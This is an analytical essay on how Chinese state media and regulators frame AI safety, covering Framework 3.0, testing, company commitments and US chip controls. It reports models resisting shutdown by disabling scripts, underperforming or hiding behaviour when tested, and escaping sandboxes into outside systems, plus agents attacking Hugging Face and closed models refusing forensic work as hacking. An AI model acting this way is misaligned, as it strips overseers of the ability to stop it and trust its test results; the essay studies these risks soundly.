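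The Global AI Governance Initiative uses the shared-risk frame, but it also contains traces of the others. It opposes using a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. It states that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, and objects to exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. The initiative names no country, but Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before Xi Jinping announced it, so most readers in Beijing would probably have understood these objections to be about the United States. It presents openness mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI, and much less as a way to make AI safe.

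In spring 2025, Zhang Xin, writing in Huanqiu, the Chinese-language edition of Global Times, accused "individual Western countries" of adding to safety risks worldwide through technology blockades. The article, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to keep a firm hold on the initiative in AI governance"), also lists risks ranging from biased algorithms and lost jobs to loss of control. English-language outlets were sometimes much blander. In the state magazine Beijing Review that September, Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, described China's aim as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against "the risks of unchecked development".

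Before 2026, the sharpest portrayal of the United States as a danger concerned Nvidia's H20, a processor that the company had made weak enough to export to China. In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the chip. On 31 July the CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain alleged "backdoors", hidden functions that would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down remotely. The suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had proposed that exported AI chips should carry location tracking, but a proposal for future chips was not evidence that the H20 contained it. The regulator published no technical proof, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

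The media campaign began the next day with a People's Daily commentary headlined "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", which called on the company to produce convincing proof that its chips were secure. On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, wrote that the H20 was not safe, advanced or environmentally friendly, and that buyers could choose not to buy it. Within days, news agencies reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

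Two of Yuyuan Tantian's three complaints are unrelated to backdoors. They are reasons to prefer another product, and Chinese chipmakers stood to gain if customers switched. A government can sincerely fear sabotage and also want to help its own industry, so the complaints don't prove that the fear was invented. They also illustrate how broadly the Chinese word *anquan* can be used. The campaign was about security in the sense of sabotage and control over supply, and had almost nothing to do with how an AI system might behave.

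### China Daily on closed models

China Daily published the fullest version of the openness frame on 29 July 2026, two days after Dario Amodei's letter on chip controls. In *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), Li Yang wrote that "security rhetoric" hid a commercial worry about how to protect a closed-source business as open competitors caught up. He noted that more than two dozen American technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, had just asked policymakers to support open-weight models, and that Anthropic was not among them. According to figures he cited from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, Chinese models handled more than half of the text that American companies processed through it.

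His best evidence is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Several leading closed models refused to help investigators analyse the attack because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking. The investigators completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face has confirmed the main point, that it used GLM-5.2 after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

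Openness helped the defenders in this case, but it would help attackers in the same way. They too can download a model and remove its safeguards, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Li mentioned Amodei's version of this objection but replied that Americans are inconsistent, accepting open models as long as they are not Chinese. That may be a fair complaint about American politics, but it has no bearing on whether releasing a dangerous model is safe.

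Li's defence of distillation has a similar gap. He wrote that Washington had shown no public evidence that Chinese companies illegally extracted model weights or data. But a company can distil a rival's model without access to its weights, so the lack of evidence for stolen weights does not refute the accusation.

### Chen Yixin's article

State Security Minister Chen Yixin's article appeared on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, on the WeChat account of China Cyberspace, the CAC's magazine. It probably wasn't a reply, despite the timing. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no mention of the American calls for a slowdown and no sign of coordinated timing. The article also ran in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026, according to the Hong Kong service etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026). An eighth issue would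 normally be August's, in which case Chen had finished writing before Amodei published. But etnet labels its page as AI-generated, so this detail needs a better source.

Chen began with ambition. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and treats innovation as the driving force, with security as the baseline. He then set out six risks, which the finance site JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives in Chinese:

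1. Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and wage "public-opinion war" and "cognitive war", which threatens political security.
2. AI makes it faster and cheaper to find software flaws and attack through them. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as markers of this change.
3. Foreign spies gather secrets with AI, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign AI products.
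4. "Relevant countries" use entity lists (blacklists of foreign companies), technical controls and closed-source ecosystems to hold others back in the name of national security.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions strain social governance, and laws lag behind.
6. AI is changing war. Chen cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

Foreign headlines focused on the second item. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) points out that Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. He also did not discuss China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies despite many attributions by Western researchers. His technical worry is common. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months.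 Records since then show an unusually high number of newly reported software flaws, but no matching rise in attacks.

Political control comes first in the list, and that order may be more revealing than the American names. Chen never mentions human extinction. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, takes this as a sign that the government worries most about people using AI to tear society apart, which could happen long before any system turned on them. Researchers and officials in China have given related reasons for dismissing the extinction debate. According to Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by The New York Times, one person asked how anyone could persuade the Party that something inside a computer threatens it when the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity. Many people in Chinese media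 and technology circles regard American warnings as "fear marketing", according to the same summary. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) found that some engineers consider the danger distant because their models still trail American ones.

### Three texts coded

Coding articles means answering the same questions about each one, so that readers can compare them without relying on a general impression of their tone. The table codes Li's column, Chen's article and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) of 16 September by the risk the writer names, whom the writer blames, the remedy proposed and the intended readers. The last piece consists of excerpts from an interview with the legal scholar Wen Yuheng by the broadcaster CCTV, although it looks like China Daily's own commentary. The paper printed a note that the views were not necessarily its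 own.

| | Li Yang, 29 July | Chen Yixin, 13 September | Wen Yuheng, 16 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk named | A closed-source monopoly that uses security as its excuse | Political subversion, then cyberattacks, leaks, technology controls, weak governance and AI in war | AI agents whose actions have effects in the physical world |
| Party blamed | Anthropic, and Washington for double standards | Hostile forces, foreign spies, unnamed countries that restrict technology, careless Chinese users | Nobody |
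| Remedy | Open models and competition instead of tighter export controls | A monitoring platform, early warnings, new laws, Chinese chips and software, fair international rules | Voluntary standards, safeguards matched to the risk, trust between major countries |
| Intended audience | Foreigners, especially in American business and politics | Chinese officials and regulators | Chinese television viewers first, then foreigners |

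The first three rows record what each man said. The last row is an inference from the language and place of publication, and is the easiest to get wrong.

None of the three proposes slower development. Wen and Chen want more monitoring or stronger safeguards, and Li wants fewer restrictions. Wen comes closest to proposing cooperation, saying that major countries should build trust and learn from each other's methods, but none of them names a test the two sides could run together or a warning they could exchange.

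The texts also differ on openness. Like Li, Chen attacks closed-source ecosystems, but in discussing leaks and espionage he also criticizes open-source agent tools, such as a program nicknamed "Lobster" that became a craze in China in early 2026. He wrote that such tools have structural problems, including outsiders taking remote control of a user's device. Wen reports that the government's new framework calls for tighter management of open-source safety. "Openness is safety" works as an argument against American restrictions, but Chinese officials responsible for security don't seem to believe it without qualification.

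The difference in blame between Li and Wen may come from the subject alone, since Li was answering a letter from an American executive and Wen was explaining a Chinese document. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that Chinese state media blame America when they write for foreigners. Chen's article exists in two languages, so comparing the versions can separate the effect of the audience from that of the subject.

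### The same article in Chinese and English

China Daily reported the article for its English readers on 16 September, in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The reporter, Cao Yin, covered all six risks and more of the remedies than most foreign outlets did. But several things that Chen wrote in Chinese are missing:

| In Chen's Chinese text | In China Daily's English report |
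|---|---|
| Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, by American companies, mark the new stage in cyberattacks | "Some countries and organizations" can find flaws and carry out sophisticated attacks |
| Hostile forces wage public-opinion war and cognitive war | Hostile forces spread rumours and stir up conflict |
| Entity lists, closed-source ecosystems and monopolised standards hold countries back | Some countries restrict access to technology and equipment |
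| AI played a growing part in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Algorithms increasingly influence the outcome of battles |
| Open-source agents such as "Lobster" are a security problem | Not mentioned |

Almost every cut makes the English version less critical of the United States, contrary to the common assumption that Chinese outlets save their complaints about America for foreigners. The cuts may have been diplomatic, since Trump and Xi were about to meet. But Cao was also compressing a long article, and editors usually remove specific examples first. The "Lobster" cut fits compression better than diplomacy, because it spares China rather than the United States. One pair of texts is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

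On 10 September, the Chinese-language service of Global Times relayed as news an Axios report that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). Three days later, the paper called Anthropic's proposals a Cold War playbook. Anthropic's warning had hardly changed, but Amodei had attached chip controls to it, which suggests that the hostility was mostly towards the controls. On 14 September, the paper's English-language article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) quoted experts who accused Washington of treating AI as a winner-takes-all race and added that no winner could escape AI's risks. The article uses the shared-risk frame to support the containment frame, since trying to win is foolish if everyone faces the same danger.

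Much Chinese coverage for domestic readers does not cast a foreign country as a threat. On 19 September, People's Daily Online's *拥抱智能变革 守护身边的网络安全* (2026) presented AI safety as an everyday matter of chatbots that collect personal details, videos that may be fake and documents that leak from office tools. Its experts recommended checking software earlier in development and monitoring it while it runs. Several worked for companies that sell such protection. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), a signed column of 4 November on a "people's line of defence" for cybersecurity, opened with questions Xi had asked in July, including how people should live with machines once machines begin to think.

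### Counting instead of choosing examples

These texts are all prominent, so they can show that a frame exists but not how common it is. Researchers measure how common a frame is through content analysis. They collect a large sample of articles by a fixed rule, write down how to classify them, have at least two people classify the same articles separately to check whether they agree, and then count the articles in each category.

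*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?*, by Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer, compared discussion of AI in general on WeChat and People's Daily Online. Discussion on both was largely positive, with little criticism of the technology, and companies produced much of the discussion on WeChat. These findings are useful background for the optimism in later articles, but the study predates ChatGPT and was not about loss of control or American motives. It therefore cannot show what share of Chinese articles on AI safety since 2023 present the subject as a means of containing China.

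A study that could do so would need to sample Chinese and English editions over the same weeks, so that a change in subject isn't mistaken for a difference in audience. It would also need to separate the two meanings of *anquan*. A keyword search for "AI *anquan*" would return the H20 commentaries, advice about office software and Chen on political rumours, along with anything on AI escaping human control. Counting all of these together would make Chinese concern about extreme risks look much greater than it is.

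### How far commentary reveals policy

Paul Godwin and Alice Miller made the best-known case for reading official Chinese words as signals in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013). They examined crises in which Beijing used force, including Korea in 1950, the Indian border in 1962, the Soviet border in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. In these crises, the warnings came from increasingly senior sources, rising from routine protests and press comment to formal government statements and leaders' speeches, and the wording moved from vague displeasure to explicit threats. Someone who followed both changes could have seen the danger growing. Godwin and Miller found the same pattern in cases where the warnings seem to have worked and Beijing held back, such as the American escalation in Vietnam after 1965.

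In those crises China had good reason to signal clearly, because it wanted its enemy to understand it. Beijing has less need to be clear about AI safety, where it is mostly criticising a proposal or describing a risk. The method still works well for the H20 dispute. A regulator acted, the Party's main newspaper made a specific demand of a named company, and the state broadcaster's account told buyers they could do without the product. Reports of official pressure on buyers followed. Anyone who dismissed the commentaries as propaganda would have missed a change in policy.

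Tough words can also be useful to a government that does not plan to act. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe, reports two survey experiments on Chinese citizens' views of territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents read different versions of what their government had said and done, and rated its performance. They disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force, but vague threats raised approval even when the government did not act on them.

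If people react to AI disputes as they do to territorial disputes, which is uncertain, Beijing risks almost nothing by accusing Anthropic of a Cold War mentality. The accusation pleases readers at home and leaves the government free to negotiate. Backing down from a public promise never to accept a limit on AI development would be embarrassing, but none of the September texts contained such a promise.

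Among Chinese state media, Global Times most often misleads foreign readers, because it often takes a harsher line than official policy. Before Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, the paper's former editor Hu Xijin suggested on Twitter that Chinese forces could shoot down her escort aircraft, but they did not. The September 2026 editorial against Anthropic was also a poor guide to policy, since within two weeks Beijing had agreed to talks with Washington on advanced AI.

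Press comment, including Chen's article and the "fear marketing" coverage, can also understate how worried Chinese officials are about losing control of AI. In 2024, drafters working under the CAC wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that copies itself, gathers resources and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. Xi warned of a loss of control in June 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar quoted there, says Beijing is hostile to a slowdown because it sees one as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

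A text deserves weight as evidence of whether China will cooperate on AI safety if its author can commit an institution and it asks for or promises something definite. A People's Daily commentator article that endorsed an incident line by name would qualify, especially if Xinhua and the ministries then repeated the wording. Chen's article qualifies in part. It is good evidence of the state security ministry's concerns and its wish for a monitoring platform, but Chen has no authority over diplomacy, and his call for fair international rules does not commit China to anything.

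Accusations about motives, quotations from professors and Global Times editorials are mostly uninformative for this purpose, as are phrases that have appeared in nearly every official text since 2023, such as the call to oppose monopolies and barriers. A reader learns nothing new when these phrases appear, but might if they disappeared. By the same standard, the removal of two American model names from an English news report is too small a change to count unless it happens again.

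## China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 and safety work in Chinese laboratories

On 14 September 2026, the day the foreign ministry condemned fearmongering about AI, the standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework lists the risks of AI at length and advises companies, regulators and users on how to handle them. According to the release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the CAC's data and technology centre helped draft it. The framework is therefore a better guide to the regulator's views than newspaper commentary.

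Version 3.0 was probably not a reply to Dario Amodei's essay of two days earlier, since TC260 had published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, and it launched both 2.0 and 3.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week. But the government quickly used the new version in its diplomacy. On 15 September 2026 Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry's spokesman, answered questions about the American warnings by citing version 3.0 among China's efforts to keep AI under control, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

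### Guidance with a regulator behind it

The framework is not legally binding. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar whose interview China Daily excerpted, told the state broadcaster CCTV that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He added that firms that follow it should earn more trust from customers. Chinese companies that depend on the CAC's goodwill to launch their next product also have an incentive to follow it.

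The binding duties are in other documents, chiefly the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services of 2023. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the measures apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The company may have to pass a security assessment and file its model before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. After launch, it must control content, protect users and label what the AI produces.

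Because these duties apply only to services offered to the public, they fit some frontier risks badly. A model can do damage before it has any customers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated, and Kimi K3 bypassed its British sandbox in a test. Zhao also points out that merely releasing a model's weights may not count as providing a service to the public, although many Chinese companies distribute their best models this way.

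Version 3.0 goes further than the law by asking developers to validate safety during training. But, as Zhao notes, it doesn't give independent evaluators an enforceable right to be in the laboratory while that happens. American law doesn't either, and Amodei's embedded evaluators are a voluntary commitment.

### Loss of control in the three versions

All three versions address AI escaping human control, each more concretely than the last. The table's wording for 2024 and 2025 follows CNA.

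| Version | How the drafters describe loss of control | Main change in the rest of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | They cannot rule out that a future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness, seek power and compete with humans for control | Separate advice for each group, such as developers and users |
| 2.0 (2025) | AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then gather resources, copy itself and seek power | Advice for each stage of a system's life, and a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
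| 3.0 (2026) | Some models have reportedly resisted shutdown, hidden their behaviour in tests and broken into outside systems | Separate sections on agents and on robots, and an appendix on managing agents |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites incidents, whereas the 2024 and 2025 versions imagined a future system. A box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour" describes models that were ordered to shut down and kept working, in some cases by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. It describes other models that detected they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. It also describes models that broke out of an isolated test environment to raise their scores and entered real systems outside. The framework attributes these accounts to industry reports and names no company, but the break-in closely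 resembles the attack on Hugging Face.

Framework 3.0 concludes that such behaviour threatens both people's ability to interrupt an AI system and the validity of safety tests. The second problem undermines most of the remedies governments are considering, because a good result may show only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

Version 3.0 sorts risks into three families: inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology; application risks, which come from how people use it; and derivative risks, which are its wider effects on society. Its introduction to the list still puts escape from human control among the derivative risks, along with damage to the environment and to ethical norms. But the box on shutdown and deception is in the section on inherent risks, a few lines below "hallucination", the tendency of models to make things up. Version 3.0 therefore treats this behaviour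 as a present defect that engineers can test for and try to repair.

They are also less partisan about open-weight models than China Daily's columnists. They object that the maker of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit, but also that anyone can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and nobody can push a fix to every copy.

### Self-improvement and catastrophic risk

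The preface to AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 follows its warning about recursive self-improvement with a call for vigilance, but it sets no threshold at which a developer should slow down. A page later, the framework calls innovation and development the "first priority" of AI governance. It shares part of Amodei's diagnosis but does not adopt his limit on the speed of development.

Much of the preface's language comes from a speech Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai in July 2026, printed in People's Daily (2026). The opening sentence, about an unprecedentedly active period of innovation, repeats a passage from the speech almost word for word. The preface also presents the framework as part of the search for answers to four questions Xi raised: how humans should get along with machines that think, how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology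 challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit as the gap between countries widens. Chinese officials routinely quote Xi, so the borrowing is weak evidence of how worried anyone is. It does show that a standards committee can discuss loss of control without departing from the leadership's line.

For international work, the most promising part of version 3.0 is a commitment to "actively study" shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Studying principles is far short of accepting them, and the framework does not specify who would agree to them. A separate passage on cooperation names the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led body, as a platform for aligning rules and technical standards. American officials are unlikely to want a rival's organisation to write the rules, but the framework names it only as one example of an open and authoritative platform, which leaves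 room for talks elsewhere.

Under the framework, regulators should also grade risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. American proposals such as Amodei's focus on what a model can do. The two approaches could produce different ratings for a very capable model that a company uses only internally. A capability test might place it among the most dangerous systems in the world, but its small number of users could lower its grade under the Chinese framework, depending on how assessors weigh the three factors.

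### Export controls as a safety risk

In item 2.1.4(c), the framework accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies, export controls and other coercive measures to hold back development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. It says this creates a serious risk that supplies of chips, software, tools and services will be cut off. The framework names no country, but the United States is the obvious target. The complaint first appeared in version 1.0.

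The framework classes the item as an inherent risk, alongside models that deceive their testers. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews calls it the most notable clause in the document and concludes that the two governments enter talks with different definitions of the threat. Amodei considers a ban on selling advanced chips to China part of a safety plan, while TC260 considers it a hazard that a safety plan should reduce.

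The Chinese position is reasonable in some cases. If a hospital runs an AI system on foreign software, losing the supplier's security updates could create a safety risk. But the clause does not distinguish between that hospital and a company that cannot buy enough chips to train a larger model. The company's problem is commercial, and its chip shortage may even delay the dangerous abilities that the rest of the framework warns about.

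Because both fall under *anquan*, a Chinese company can count a switch to Huawei chips as a safety improvement even if its models behave no better. If American and Chinese officials agreed to work through "inherent safety risks" in order, they would reach export controls before AI agents. Negotiators could avoid this by choosing individual items, such as resistance to shutdown, instead of adopting either side's whole list.

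Appendix 3, which sets out principles for trustworthy AI, mixes the subjects in a similar way. According to OhmyNews, its principles include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These two principles concern how countries should treat each other rather than how to build a reliable model.

### The rules for AI agents

China is moving fastest towards binding rules on AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover from the damage. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. CNA describes these provisions as rules that "require" action, whereas The Straits Times calls them guidelines, so it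 is uncertain how far a regulator could punish a company for not following them.

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would be much firmer. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its value will depend on whether it contains tests that an agent can fail. For instance, a tester could order an agent to stop halfway through a task, then check whether every process had ended. A standard that only told companies to "strengthen management" would add little to the May policy.

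Appendix 2 of version 3.0 offers some material for such tests. As OhmyNews describes it, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task needs, and a human should approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and end any processes still running. The commentary compares this to managing staff, from hiring to departure. These ordinary computer security precautions would make an escape harder, but they would not reveal whether a model was hiding its abilities.

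TC260 has added two non-mandatory practice guides. In July 2026 it published one on deploying and using agents safely, and on 18 September it opened another, on developing them, to public comment. On 1 September, the senior CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside them.

### How China tests models

In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a cyberspace research institute that helped draft version 3.0, describes three layers of checking, in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, admits in the same report that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of a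 model's safeguards.

The most prominent state tester is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Its safety benchmark, launched in 2024, included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". According to the newsletter ChinAI, the update that CAICT published in May 2025 reported only on hallucination. All fifteen models made things up more than 10 per cent of the time, but these results do not measure whether a model would resist its operators.

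CAICT overhauled the benchmark in February 2026 and gave much more attention to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, but participation is voluntary, so a company with a worrying model can stay away. The benchmark will help foreigners judge Chinese models only if CAICT publishes the frontier results as well as the hallucination scores.

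Concordia AI tests leading models itself through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In an August update, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. A more capable model can do more harm with the same safeguards, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that developers have become careless, but it suggests that safeguards are not keeping up.

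Concordia AI also helped write the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it published in July 2025 with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. This framework is separate from TC260's and is the closest Chinese equivalent to the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. It has two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, after which a developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. A "red line" marks an intolerable risk, after which a developer should suspend development or deployment.

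The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models for seven risks, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and strategic deception. It found that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. These results, which predate the models of 2026, show that a Chinese state-backed laboratory can run dangerous-capability tests and publish unwelcome findings, but not that commercial developers have agreed to stop at its red lines.

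### What the companies do

Chinese companies have made voluntary safety promises. In July 2025 CAICT and several partners presented the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, which built on pledges an industry alliance published in December 2024. It added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, and CAICT said it would work with the signatories on disclosure and testing to implement the promises.

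Individual companies have since taken some visible steps. Concordia AI's briefings from September and October 2026 report that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks and ByteDance set up a safety department. They also cover DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. A staged release is especially valuable for an open-weight model because the developer can look for problems before it loses the ability to withdraw the model. But unlike a published test result, neither a staged release nor a new department shows outsiders how dangerous a model was before the company acted.

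The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, has compared what companies disclose. For its AI Safety Index, outside experts grade each company on evidence in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They use American school grades, from A down to F. The edition of July 2025 found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did not, and nor did the American companies Meta and xAI. The overall grades in the December 2025 edition were:

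| Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

All three Chinese companies received a D or lower, but so did two American ones, xAI and Meta, so nationality explains only part of the gap. The institute cautioned in July that its index rewards voluntary disclosure and self-governance, which are less customary in China, where state regulation plays a larger role. That is a fair defence for risks the state regulates, but a weaker one for dangerous capabilities, since the CAC's own official says China still lacks some of the necessary tests. The grades also predate the steps that Concordia AI reported in autumn 2026.

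According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank found the same weakness when it tested coding models around the end of 2025. Most of the models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

### Frontier risk, political control and industrial policy

Those who think Beijing takes frontier risk seriously can point to a consistent record. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in version 2.0 of the framework, a year before Amodei's essay. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a set of Chinese official statements compiled by an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes Xi's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Emergency response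 measures for catastrophic AI risk* notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and infers that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. That inference goes too far, since governments also plan for disasters they consider unlikely, but the listing does give officials a reason to prepare.

Sceptics look at what officials mean by safety and what they do about it. China Media Project argues that the Party's political goals remain central to AI policy, and that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A system that reliably refuses to discuss human rights would count as safe under some Chinese rules. The clause on export controls applies the language of safety to industrial policy. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models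 accepted that humans could lose control of highly advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considers China's willingness to make and keep strong international commitments on AI safety "low", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States could not verify Chinese promises. Both objections are about agreements between states, but a government might break a treaty and still test its own models carefully, because an AI agent that escaped in Shenzhen would reach Chinese computers too.

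Political control and concern about frontier risk are also less opposed than they appear in this dispute. The Communist Party insists on controlling information, so it has a selfish reason to fear AI systems that nobody controls. It has also built a system of filings, inspections and launch approvals, which officials could use to keep a dangerous model off the market. They showed that they can hold products back when they delayed chatbots in 2023, although the regulator was then mainly concerned with content.

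A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* probably gave the most accurate description of Beijing's position before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in spring 2026, saying that safety had risen much higher on the agenda but the government had not decided what to think of it. Version 3.0 suggests that the regulator has since become more convinced that the danger is real. But China still gives priority to development, and few tests are publicly documented, which suggests that it has not yet decided how much growth to give up for safety. If the mandatory standard requires agents to pass shutdown and containment tests, and the CAC holds back a popular product that fails them, the sceptics will have a much weaker case.

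## Restrictions on chips, models and researchers

To test an AI system for dangerous behaviour, researchers need a model, chips to run it on and colleagues who know what to look for. The American and Chinese governments restrict the movement of all three, and American AI companies set their own rules on which foreigners may use their models. Hardly any of these measures target safety research, but several affect it. Chip controls probably block less safety work than the rules on who may use a model, although they cause the most heated disputes between Washington and Beijing.

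### Chip controls and rented computing power

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules a year later. BIS (2023) said that China would use the technology to modernise its armed forces in ways that threatened the United States and its allies.

BIS loosened the controls in January 2026. It had presumed it would refuse licences to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, China and Macau together may receive no more than half as many units of a chip as customers in the United States do, and each buyer must screen its users so that barred organisations cannot use the chips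 remotely.

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

On 16 November 2026 BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Chips already installed in a foreign data centre can also need authorisation if the operator starts using them to provide such access, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers foreign subsidiaries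 of Chinese companies and customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling.

The threshold of 12 million is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A chip's processing performance is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 16,000. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives a figure of 750 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330, which is also right because it refers to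 newer chips that are more than twice as powerful.

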